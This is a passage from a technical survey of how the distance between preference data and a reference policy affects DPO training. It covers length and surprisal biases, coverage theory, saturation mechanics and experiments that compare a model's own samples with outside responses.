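The bias arises because tokens get easier to predict as a response goes on. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) divided reasoning responses into 20 bins by token position and found that the average log-probability rose steadily from the first bin to the last. Longer responses have a larger share of later tokens, so their average log-probability is higher. Suppose the first 50 tokens of any answer have a negative log-likelihood of 2 nats each and all later ones have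 0.8. A 100-token answer then averages 1.40 nats per token, which is above a limit of 1.2, while a 400-token answer in the same style averages 0.95, which is below it.

A filter with a single limit would therefore favour long responses. That matters for DPO because judges already tend to prefer long answers. The fix is to compare each response with the reference policy's own samples of similar length. *UMAS* (2026), a study of uncertainty in systems of several cooperating models, uses length quartiles in this way. Across its 20 settings, length alone separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of 66, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Within quartiles, the score fell to 56, so grouping removed most, but not all, of the effect of length.

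*UMAS* uses total log-probabilities because its method predicted correctness less well with per-token values. Any signal in response length can help predict correctness, but the effect of length is unwanted when comparing a dataset with the reference policy's own samples.

### Rare tokens hidden in the average

The average negative log-likelihood per token can be low even when a few tokens are very unlikely under the reference policy. For example, a 200-token response with 197 tokens at 0.5 nats each and three at 12 nats each averages 0.67 nats per token, which is below a limit of 1.2. But each of those three tokens has a probability of about 6 in a million, and the chance of sampling all three at those points is about $2\times10^{-16}$.

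If an annotator corrects "two dogs" to "three dogs" in a model's description of a photograph, the chosen and rejected responses differ in only one token, and the model may have assigned that token a very low probability. The average per-token surprisal of the two responses will still be nearly identical. The reference margin isolates the change better, because the shared tokens before it cancel exactly and those after it mostly cancel.

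For responses with less in common, it helps to record the highest single-token surprisal, or the number of tokens above a cutoff such as 8 nats, and to compare it with the same figure for the reference policy's own samples. The comparison is necessary because those samples also contain unlikely tokens. At temperature 1, a model picks a token from the least likely 1% of its distribution about once in every hundred tokens, so a 300-token answer will contain about three.

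## Theory: why distance from the reference could matter to DPO

The DPO loss contains no penalty for improbable text. At the first step, when the sigmoid factor is one half for every pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

The factor β/2 is the same whether the two responses are the model's own samples or text it would almost never write. Any effect of distance must therefore come from the gradients inside the brackets, from later training steps, or from what the dataset leaves out.

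### Can DPO learn a response that the reference would never write?

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can never learn a chosen response whose reference probability is close to zero. Their reasoning is that if the trained policy gives a response some positive probability while the reference's probability for it tends to zero, the KL divergence between them tends to infinity. Zhang and colleagues repeat the argument.

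The limit is correct, but language models don't reach it. They turn raw scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero. Every response therefore has a finite cost. Suppose the reference gives a response a probability of $e^{-200}$, and the trained policy raises it to 0.01 while shrinking all other responses in proportion. The divergence is

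$$0.01\,\log\frac{0.01}{e^{-200}}+0.99\,\log 0.99\;\approx\;1.94\ \text{nats}$$

At β = 0.1, the penalty in the objective is 0.19 units of reward.

Because the policy writes the response only once in a hundred attempts, the response's reward has to beat the average by about 19 to offset the penalty of 0.19. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap that large means annotators would prefer the other response less than once in 100 million comparisons. With a more ordinary gap of 2, which corresponds to an 88% preference, the optimal policy multiplies the response's relative probability by $e^{20}$, raising its log-probability from −200 nats to about −180. Learning is therefore possible, contrary to what Yang and colleagues claim, although they are right that the optimum leaves such a response very unlikely.

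The same arithmetic applies to the model's own text, however. A 300-token sample from the model at 0.9 nats per token has a log-likelihood of −270, and the optimal policy won't reproduce that exact string either. Training only needs to raise the probability of the choices that make a response good, and a small reward can be enough to do that. Suppose the annotator changes "two dogs" to "three dogs", where the reference gives "two" a probability close to one and "three" a probability of one in a million. If the correction is worth 2 units of reward and β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes "three" about 485 times as often as "two". The argument is therefore strongest for long responses that differ throughout from what the reference would write, and weak for lightly corrected ones like those in RLHF-V, although Yang and colleagues apply it to them too.

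DPO's loss also differs from the objective it is derived from, in that it never computes the KL divergence. With a single label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the policy's margin grows, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* notes that if every rater prefers the chosen response, the optimal margin is infinite. In practice, the policy stops moving because the weight on each pair shrinks and training ends.

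At the start of training, every pair has weight β/2, even if its chosen response is very improbable, because the policy and the reference give each response the same probability. The weight can shrink only after training has changed the policy's probabilities for the pair. Zhang and colleagues also claim that the weight on a very improbable chosen response vanishes. They reason that the implicit reward goes to infinity as the reference probability in its denominator goes to zero, but at the start of training the numerator is equally small.

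Yang and colleagues' second argument allows for this. They expect the first update to raise the chosen response's implicit reward so much that the weight collapses while the response is still too unlikely for the policy to generate. This would probably take more than one update, but the mechanism is more plausible than an absolute barrier.

### How a distant pair can saturate early

The mechanism depends on improbable responses gaining log-likelihood faster than probable ones, and they generally do. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits is $1-p$ at that token's own logit, where $p$ is its probability, and at every other logit it is minus that other token's probability. With only two tokens, of probability 0.9 and 0.1, the gradient is (0.1, −0.1) for the likely token and (−0.9, 0.9) for the unlikely one, and the lengths of these vectors are 0.14 and 1.27. A small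 step along the gradient raises the log-probability in proportion to the square of the length, so the unlikely token gains 81 times as much at the same learning rate.

Measurements on full models show the same pattern. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) found that, in reinforcement learning, the gradient norm over all of a model's parameters was roughly proportional to one minus the token's probability. *ConfPO* (2025) studied preference optimisation with 7B Mistral and 8B Llama models and found that the gradient of a token's log-probability also shrinks as the model's confidence rises.

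The effect levels off quickly because the gradient with respect to the logits has a norm of at most $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. A token with a probability of one in a million therefore produces a gradient barely larger than a token with a probability of one in a hundred. The number of surprising tokens in a response matters more than how improbable the least likely one is.

The effect also disappears at the first token where the two responses differ, because the chosen and rejected tokens there come from the same next-token distribution. Subtracting their gradients leaves +1 for the chosen token, −1 for the rejected one and zero for the rest, whatever their probabilities. Only the gradients of later tokens, which follow different text, depend on the tokens' probabilities. A pair that differs in one corrected word should therefore show little of this effect.

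Suppose every token of a 40-token chosen response is unlikely under the reference, at 5 nats each, so the response's log-probability is −200 nats. At β = 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 4.6 cuts the sigmoid factor in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.01. That gap corresponds to a shift of 46 nats in the policy's log-probability margin between the chosen and rejected responses. Even if the whole shift comes from the chosen response, it ends at −154 nats, or 3.85 nats per token. If the policy's own samples average 0.9 nats per token, the chosen response is still very unlike them when the pair has almost stopped contributing to the gradient. A chosen response of the same length that starts at 0.9 nats per token can gain at most 36 nats, so it could become near-certain before the pair saturates.

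In practice, the chosen response gains less than this, because part of the shift comes from the rejected response becoming less likely. DPO often lowers the likelihood of the chosen response too, which is a known side effect.

Saturation depends heavily on β. The sigmoid factor falls to 0.01 after a shift of 4.6 nats at β = 1, but only after 460 nats at β = 0.01, which is more than enough to make the example response near-certain. Saturation also depends on response length, because the loss depends on total nats. At β = 0.1, where the required shift is 46 nats, a 400-token response can reach it with an average gain of 0.115 nats per token, while a 40-token response needs 1.15.

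Large gradients also affect the other pairs in a batch. All pairs start with the same weight, so those with many improbable tokens contribute most to the first updates. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* treats this as a problem because the gradients of such tokens outweigh the equally important gradients of likely ones. However, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that excluding low-probability tokens from training made reasoning performance worse. In both papers, the model had sampled the tokens itself, so neither result shows whether improbable tokens from another writer are as useful.

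### Where the probability goes

DPO adjusts the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, but the policy's probabilities must sum to one, so the probabilities of other responses change too. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* has a theorem that seems to rule this out: a gradient step leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response could not occur in the dataset. The proof treats each response's log-ratio between policy and reference as a separate free variable and drops second-order terms in the learning rate.

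Real models share parameters between responses. Without this sharing, a model could learn nothing from DPO about new prompts. Even with a separate logit for every response, the theorem would hold only up to a common rescaling. The next table shows what happens if an update adds 1 to the chosen response's logit and subtracts 1 from the rejected response's logit.

| Case | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses |
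|---|---|---|---|
| Likely chosen response, before | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| Likely chosen response, after | 0.680 | 0.153 | 0.167 |
| Unlikely chosen response, before | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| Unlikely chosen response, after | 0.004 | 0.268 | 0.728 |

The margin rises by 2 nats in both cases, so the loss falls by the same amount. But when the chosen response is unlikely, nearly all the probability that the rejected response loses goes to responses that nobody compared. These keep their probabilities relative to one another, so the policy just produces the reference's other usual responses more often. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* raises a similar concern about runs in which both responses become less likely, because the probability must then move to sequences outside the data, which may be undesirable.

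This is perhaps the clearest way distance could do harm, but it happens only when the chosen response is unlikely and the rejected one is likely. If both have a probability of 0.001, the same update barely changes the probabilities of the other responses. Such a pair is wasted but harmless if we ignore the effects of shared parameters.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also shows that, under the same assumptions, a response that does occur in the data becomes more likely if it wins more of its comparisons than the current policy predicts. At the first step the policy predicts 50% for every pair, so any response that wins more than half of its comparisons becomes more likely, however improbable it is.

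### The optimum depends on who wrote which response

The same paper derives the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones. Then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The result does not require the Bradley–Terry model, but it assumes unlimited data, a policy that can take any form, and independent draws of the chosen and rejected responses. Independence rarely holds in practice. In UltraFeedback, for example, a chosen response with a score of 2 can only be paired with a rejected response that scored lower.

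The reference probability enters the formula to the first power, while the ratio from the data is raised to the power 1/β. Suppose the reference opens 1% of its answers with a heading, as do 60% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. If we treat "heading" and "no heading" as the only two responses, the ratio is 3 for a heading and 0.5 for none, so the optimal policy's odds of using a heading are $6^{1/\beta}$ times the reference's. At β = 1, the optimal policy uses a heading just under 6% of the time. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 60 million and the policy practically always uses one.

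In this analysis, a low reference probability is only a minor obstacle. The greater danger is that DPO exaggerates any difference between chosen and rejected responses, including irrelevant ones. If one outside model wrote both responses, its habits appear about equally often in both and mostly cancel. If a stronger model wrote the chosen responses and the reference wrote the rejected ones, the ratio also reflects every stylistic difference between the two models. The chosen responses in these two datasets could still have the same surprisal.

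A related theorem covers the case where chosen responses come from a fixed source and the current policy generates the rejected responses throughout training. For small β, the gradient is then close to that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a penalty for drifting from the reference. At the first step, every pair has the same weight. The gradient of a policy's log-likelihood, averaged over its own samples, is zero because its probabilities must sum to one. The rejected responses therefore contribute nothing on average, which leaves fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Fine-tuning is the usual way to teach a model text that it would not have written, which is another reason to doubt that DPO can never learn such text.

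### Coverage asks the opposite question from surprisal

Surprisal measures how unlikely the dataset's responses are under the reference policy. Theorists more often study coverage, which is whether the dataset includes the responses a good policy would produce.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that global coverage is necessary and sufficient for DPO and similar offline methods to converge to the optimal policy. Roughly, global coverage means that any response a candidate policy might favour has a reasonable chance of appearing in the data. Online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage, which applies this requirement to a smaller set of policies, such as those near the reference. The difference arises because DPO's loss depends only on responses in the dataset, so the policy can drift from the reference on other responses without changing the loss. Online reinforcement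 learning samples from the policy and penalises drift where it occurs. The paper's hybrid algorithm keeps the offline preference pairs but computes a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) puts a number on coverage. It bounds how far a learned policy falls short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by the squared error in the learned reward differences, averaged over the data and multiplied by $C/\beta$, where

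$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the optimal policy gives a certain kind of answer 20% of the time and that kind makes up 0.1% of the data, $C$ is at least 200. For the same average error, the upper bound on the shortfall is then at least 200 times as large as it would be with perfect coverage, though the actual shortfall may be much smaller.

A dataset can have good coverage and high surprisal, or poor coverage and low surprisal. If every response is the same safe answer that the reference usually gives, the dataset passes an upper limit on surprisal but has very poor coverage. A varied dataset that mixes responses that are likely and unlikely under the reference may fail the limit and still cover the good answers well. Filtering by surprisal can even reduce coverage, because it removes the best answers to prompts where the reference rarely writes them.

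Coverage theory also does not always favour the policy's own samples. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives one fixed set of labelled pairs from its starting policy. In the worst case, the number of pairs it needs grows in proportion to a coverage coefficient $C$, which is similar to the ratio above but computed from features of the responses. If another model wrote the responses, that model's coverage replaces the starting policy's. In this theory, GPT-4's responses would therefore be better data than a single batch of the policy's own samples if they covered the target policy better.

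The guaranteed advantage comes from sampling again after each update. Every round brings the policy closer to the target, so its next samples cover the target better and are more informative. To reach an error of ε, the offline learner needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. On-policy DPO needs the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ limits how far the target can be from the starting policy. With $C$ = 1,000, $R$ = 5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the offline learner needs 100,000 pairs and on-policy DPO needs about 3,900. Even with resampling, the first round needs around $C$ pairs to make progress.

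These results assume Bradley–Terry preferences, labels that follow the true preferences, and a simplified policy whose logits are linear in fixed features. The size of the advantage could be quite different for a real language model.

Kim and colleagues also analyse a mixture in which half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed before training. This mixture removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds. The fixed distribution is designed to cover the possible features evenly, regardless of how likely the reference policy is to produce the responses. This is a theoretical case for keeping some off-policy data, but building the exact design requires the features of every possible response, which isn't feasible for free-form text.

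### When the mix of responses changes the optimum

Under the Bradley–Terry model, coverage affects how much data DPO needs but not necessarily the policy it would reach with unlimited data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* points out that the optimum can be the same whichever distribution generates the responses, provided that every response can occur. This requires the preferences to fit the model exactly.

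Preferences can give a clear ranking and still not fit the Bradley–Terry model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for the model to fit, the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A must sum to zero for any three responses. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 73% of the time. Each of these preferences has log-odds of about 1, but under Bradley–Terry the log-odds of A over C would have to be about 2, an 88% preference. A larger model doesn't fix this, because DPO gives each response a single score and no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. DPO has to compromise in a way that depends on which comparisons are most common in the data.

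*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses this mainly for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss. The optimal IPO policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with that response's average win rate against the responses in the dataset. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. If the three responses are equally common, B has a higher average win rate than A, 62% against 55%, counting a comparison with itself as 50%, even though A usually beats both of the others. If C makes up only 10% of the data and A and B share the rest equally, A leads by 53% to 52%. When a dataset contains many weak responses, IPO can therefore give a larger factor to the response that beats those most reliably than to one that usually beats every other response.

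Sampling from the policy itself carries its own risk. If preferences have a strong consistent order, sampling the better responses more often can widen the gaps between responses in the optimum. When each round's policy generates the next round's data, these gaps can grow until the policy gives nearly all its probability to one response. With cyclic preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors, the policy can oscillate instead. Simulations on small preference tables built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, showed both outcomes. The simulations didn't train a language model, but the paper derives similar results for DPO.

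Replacing the reference with the latest policy in every round makes collapse more likely. Kim and colleagues also advise against it because each round would apply the full reward again, so after ten rounds the policy would have shifted ten times as far as the objective specifies.

### Pairs that the reference ranks the wrong way

Pairs with a large negative reference margin can still pass a distance filter. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* shows what perfect training would do with such a pair. If a share $a$ of raters prefer the chosen response, the optimal policy's margin is

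$$m^*=m_{\text{ref}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

With 80% agreement and β = 0.1, the margin at the optimum is 13.9 nats higher than at the start. That is enough to correct the order of a pair that starts at −10 nats, but not one that starts at −50.

Actual training falls well short of this. In a run with Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when validation loss was lowest. Zephyr-7B-DPO, a public model, gave the chosen response the higher total probability in 42% of pairs from another dataset, AlpacaFarm, whereas perfect training would have achieved about 99% at the median β. The score is low partly because chosen responses tend to be longer, but it was still only 54% after dividing by length.

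The same paper reports fine-tuning several pretrained models on the chosen responses, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend before DPO. This did not noticeably improve how the models ranked responses. Fine-tuning on chosen responses can make a dataset more familiar to the reference without correcting the reference's margins, because it provides no information about which responses are worse.

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why DPO corrects so few pairs. DPO weights a pair by how far the policy's margin has risen above the reference margin, not by whether the policy ranks the pair correctly. The weight can therefore shrink while the ranking is still wrong, which they call premature satisfaction. In their example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy's margin has risen to −1. The policy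 still prefers the rejected response, but the sigmoid factor that weights the pair has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.119.

At β = 0.1, the same movement would leave the factor at 0.45, so small negative margins matter little in typical runs. A rise from −30 to −10 would reproduce the drop to 0.119. Premature satisfaction is therefore mainly a problem for margins of tens or hundreds of nats, and many margins that large reflect differences in length.

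To address this, Yuan and colleagues treat every negative reference margin as zero. In their example, this would make the sigmoid factor 0.73 and keep it above one half until the policy ranked the pair correctly. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on instruction-following benchmarks. Choosing a better reference would not have been enough, because even the best of three Llama-3-8B references they measured had a negative margin on about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

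Whether premature satisfaction is a flaw depends on what DPO is meant to achieve. If the goal is the KL-regularised objective, the policy should move a limited distance from the reference and stop, even if the rejected response remains more likely. Yuan and colleagues object that the model generates text without the reference, so only the policy's own probabilities matter then. But correct rankings don't guarantee good text. In the Pythia models tracked in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but as the weights moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

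### What experiments could check

The mechanisms lead to different predictions, most of which researchers can test with quantities that a training run already computes.

| Mechanism | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute barrier | Pairs with a nearly impossible chosen response have no effect | Train with and without them |
| Early saturation | Weights on distant pairs fall while their chosen responses are still much more surprising than own samples; a smaller β delays this | Record each pair's weight and log-likelihoods during training |
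| Probability moving elsewhere | New samples resemble neither response, especially when the chosen one was unlikely and the rejected one likely | Compare samples before and after training |
| Contrast between writers | At equal distance, style changes more when different models wrote the two responses | Vary who wrote the rejected response |
| Coverage | Repeated resampling beats a single batch of own samples, and outside responses help most where the reference rarely answers well | Vary the number of rounds and the share of outside responses |
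| Negative reference margin | Wrongly ranked pairs stay that way at any distance, and clipping the margin helps mainly on them | Group pairs by both margin and surprisal |

The most common experiment replaces another model's responses with samples from the reference policy, which can change all of these at once. It usually changes response quality too, since a small model's best sample may be worse than GPT-4's answer. To isolate distance, an experiment has to compare responses that a judge rates equally good but that have different probabilities under the reference policy.

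## Experiments that swap the source of the pairs

The most direct way to test the effect of distance is to train a model on pairs of its own samples, train an identical copy on pairs that other models or people wrote, and compare the two. Many studies of on-policy data instead compare training on a fixed dataset with continual sampling, which draws new samples from the policy as it changes. Continual sampling can help for reasons that an audit before training can't detect, because later samples come from policies that don't exist yet. The comparisons that matter most for auditing a dataset therefore use one-off sampling, where both sets of pairs are complete before DPO starts.

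### The studies that made own samples the common advice

Three studies from April and May 2024 helped to establish on-policy data as the default recommendation. Most of their evidence comes from continual sampling.

Tajwar and colleagues asked when fresh samples help most. They began with a toy problem in which a response is a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the reward is known exactly. Training repeatedly drew a batch of samples and raised the probability of the best ones. With the total number of samples fixed, larger batches slowed learning because more updates used stale samples. The slowdown was substantial when the reference rarely produced the highest-reward responses, and much milder when those responses were close to the reference's most likely output.

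Language models showed the same pattern in tests with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, when the reward depended on response length. When the reward favoured the shortest possible responses, which the reference seldom wrote, drawing 64 samples at a time worked better than drawing 256. When it favoured responses of average length, the batch size hardly mattered. In a third test, Tajwar and colleagues cut 95% of the responses in the preference data to short random lengths, so the data no longer resembled the reference's output. The advantage of smaller, fresher batches was even larger in this test. The value of resampling therefore seems to depend on where the best responses lie, which a dataset's average distance from the reference does not measure.

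None of these tests replaced the reference policy's own samples with another model's text. Even in the larger experiment, with Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm prompts, the reference policy generated both responses in the fixed preference data. Fresher batches also gave higher rewards there, but with two training methods other than DPO. Tajwar and colleagues did run DPO on fresh samples in the length tests. It beat DPO on fixed pairs when the target length was far from the reference policy's usual length, and otherwise performed about the same.

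Tajwar and colleagues found that the log-likelihood of the chosen responses rose when a Mistral 7B model was trained with DPO on responses from models such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whereas the log-likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses fell when Pythia-1.4B was trained on AlpacaFarm. They attribute the difference to the first dataset's more distinct responses and to the larger model's capacity. DPO can therefore raise the likelihood of text from other models, at least on average. However, this Mistral model had already been fine-tuned on GPT-3.5 responses, so the text may already have been fairly likely under it.

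### Testing explanations for the online advantage

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared an online and an offline version of IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss. Their policies were T5X models with 770 million parameters, and their data came from four public preference datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model relabelled every pair in place of human raters. The offline version trained on these pairs. The online version sampled two new responses at each step and had them labelled by a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs, so both versions started from the same preference information.

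At equal KL divergence from the starting policy, the online version generally had a higher win rate against a fixed baseline on all four datasets. Its best results were also higher, especially in summarisation and helpfulness. The online version ran with one configuration, while the offline version was tuned over three learning rates, three regularisation strengths and either 4,000 or 20,000 steps, so extra tuning can't explain the online version's advantage.

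Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations, starting with coverage. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. Although this policy was trained on exactly the same text as the online one, it did little better than a policy trained on the original data, except on general chat. Light shuffling didn't hurt performance, but heavy shuffling made it much worse. Much of the online advantage therefore came from training on each sample while it was still typical of the current policy, which a fixed dataset in random order can't reproduce, however well it covers the good responses.

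Response quality did not explain the gap either. Tang and colleagues had the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, write both responses to every prompt. A fresh copy of the starting policy improved only slightly when trained on these pairs. Accuracy at telling chosen from rejected responses also did not explain the gap, because it correlated weakly with the quality of what a policy generated. A gap between online and offline training remained on most datasets with a loss that trains the policy to imitate the better response, and it shrank only slowly as the policy grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters.

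Their last experiment comes closest to a test of distance with one-off sampling. It used the same prompts and the same golden labeller throughout, but changed which policies wrote the responses:

| Who wrote the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| The original pairs, which the starting policy had already been fine-tuned on | Among the best |
| The starting policy and the online policy after 800 steps | Among the best |
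| The online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Clearly worse |
| The online policy after 4,000 steps, for both | Clearly worse |

The more distant policies wrote better responses, but training on them worked less well. This is the strongest evidence from 2024 that distance can make a fixed dataset less useful. Low contrast between the responses doesn't explain the result, since pairing the 800-step policy with the 4,000-step policy did not solve the problem. Lower diversity might explain it, because heavy optimisation can make a policy's output more uniform.

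The original pairs worked about as well as pairs containing samples from the starting policy. The starting policy had not written the original pairs, but it had been fine-tuned on both responses in each one, so Tang and colleagues treat them as approximately its own samples. The result suggests that the responses' probability under the reference matters more than their source, although no run tested the same pairs with a reference that had not been fine-tuned on them.

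### DPO and PPO under distribution shift

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO performs worse when its pairs differ from the model's own output, partly because training moves probability to responses outside the data. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO training raised the probability of one response that the data did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO, which penalizes drift, avoided this.

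The paper's main test of distribution shift started with Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The preference data came from SafeRLHF, which has over 30,000 pairs labeled for safety and helpfulness. The preferred response in each pair was the more helpful one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Helpfulness in the table is a reward-model score relative to Beaver, the model released with SafeRLHF.

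| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca model, before preference training | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO on the dataset's pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| The same, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also dropping pairs with two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Also dropping pairs with two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on own samples, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
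| DPO on own samples, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |

Fine-tuning the reference policy on safe responses from the data raised the safety rate by 16.4 points, with the preference pairs unchanged. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to a smaller distribution shift, but training on only safe responses may also have taught the model to be safe directly.

The first round of training on the model's own samples is a one-off comparison, whereas later rounds sampled continually and replaced the reference each time. In the first round, the further fine-tuned model wrote new responses and trained on them, which raised its safety rate from 71.8% to 86.7% but lowered its helpfulness from −1.62 to −3.22. A learned reward model labelled the new pairs in place of the dataset's annotators, so the labels changed along with the text. Filtering the original responses by safety label gave a higher safety rate,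 95.8%, so the choice of comparisons to train on mattered at least as much here as who wrote the responses.

On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, the measured benefit of training a model on its own samples depended on the judge. Llama-2-7B's average score from a separate reward model was 0.611 after DPO on the dataset's pairs and 0.678 after DPO on its own samples. There was almost no difference when GPT-4 was the judge, with each model's answers preferred to the dataset's chosen responses 55% of the time.

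DPO lowered Code Llama's scores on APPS, a set of programming problems, even though the training pairs came from the model's own samples. Xu and colleagues had the model write five programs per problem and used test cases to label them, so the labels were nearly perfect. After DPO, the share of introductory problems that the 7B model solved within five attempts fell from 30.0% to 20.9%. For the 34B model, DPO lowered the share from 38.6% to 34.2%, while PPO raised it to 44.4%.

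When none of the five programs was correct, however, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response, so not all of the pairs consisted entirely of the model's own samples. Such a pair may combine an unlikely chosen response with a likely rejected one, the combination most likely to shift probability to responses outside the pair. Xu and colleagues did not check whether these pairs caused the decline.

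The results on CodeContests, a harder set, were worse. Before preference training, the 34B model solved 15.2% of the test problems when it could write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. After DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code. After DPO on its own samples instead, it solved 3.2%, still far below its score before DPO.

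### How much comes from refreshing the samples

Kim and colleagues tested their theory of continual sampling with experiments that help separate the two effects. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and ArmoRM labelled them. One version trained for three passes over a fixed set of pairs, while the other drew new samples from the updated policy before each of its three rounds. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

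| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 31.97% |
| Fixed pairs, three passes | 41.26% |
| Refreshed samples, round 1 | 39.83% |
| Refreshed samples, round 2 | 43.16% |
| Refreshed samples, round 3 | 45.44% |

If the fixed pairs came from the first batch of the model's own samples, as in the paper's summarisation experiment, a single batch accounts for 9.3 points of improvement, and refreshing it adds another 4.2. The raw win rates differ by less, at 41.18% with the single batch and 43.54% with refreshed batches.

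In the summarisation experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained either on fresh samples of its own in each of five rounds or on the first batch for five passes. Averaged over five runs, fresh samples produced clear gains, while the reused batch stopped helping early and performance declined after the first pass. Kim and colleagues call the reused batch "off-policy", but it consists entirely of the starting model's own samples. The experiment therefore shows that samples become less useful as training continues, but not that another model's responses would have been worse.

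### Swapping the source and little else

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, ran a better-controlled one-off comparison. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had undergone supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. In the UltraFeedback experiments, each model trained either on two of the dataset's responses per prompt or on its own samples, drawn at temperature 0.7. The same 27-billion-parameter reward model picked the chosen and rejected responses in both cases. Every run used DPO for one epoch on the same number of pairs. They also tried HelpSteer2, another public preference dataset, and an equal mixture of pairs from the dataset and pairs from the model's own samples. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

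| Model | Dataset | Before DPO | Dataset responses | Own samples | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | UltraFeedback | 8.52 | 14.23 | 15.17 | 20.64 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | HelpSteer2 | 8.52 | 14.74 | 15.26 | 21.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 24.36 | 27.87 | 27.28 | 29.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.36 | 24.81 | 25.09 | 29.12 |

The two sources differ by less than one point in every row, and in one row the dataset's responses are ahead. With AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, an ordinary win rate near 28% has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. Averages over eight other benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and common sense, differ by less than half a point. With the labeller and the number of pairs held fixed, the comparison does not show the large advantage that the 2024 studies had led people to expect.

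This result is limited evidence about distance because Li and Khashabi did not report how surprising UltraFeedback was to either model, so the dataset may not have been very far from the models. They also acknowledge that other hyperparameters might have revealed a gap.

Mixing the sources beat the better single source in all four cases, by 1.5 to 5.9 points. The headline average gain of 6.03 points matches the Tulu model alone, but the average across both models is 4.5. When Li and Khashabi varied the proportions on UltraFeedback, an equal split worked best for both models. This resembles the half-and-half mixture in Kim and colleagues' theory, although the theory requires even coverage of the space of responses, which UltraFeedback was not designed to provide.

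They also compared their mixture with HyPO, the hybrid algorithm from *The Importance of Online Data* that adds a KL penalty on unlabelled samples. On UltraFeedback, HyPO improved on ordinary DPO by 3.9 points for Tulu but only 0.04 for Llama. Unlabelled samples can therefore recover part of the benefit for some models, which fits the idea that uncontrolled drift on responses outside the dataset is part of the problem.

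### Reasoning and open-ended tasks

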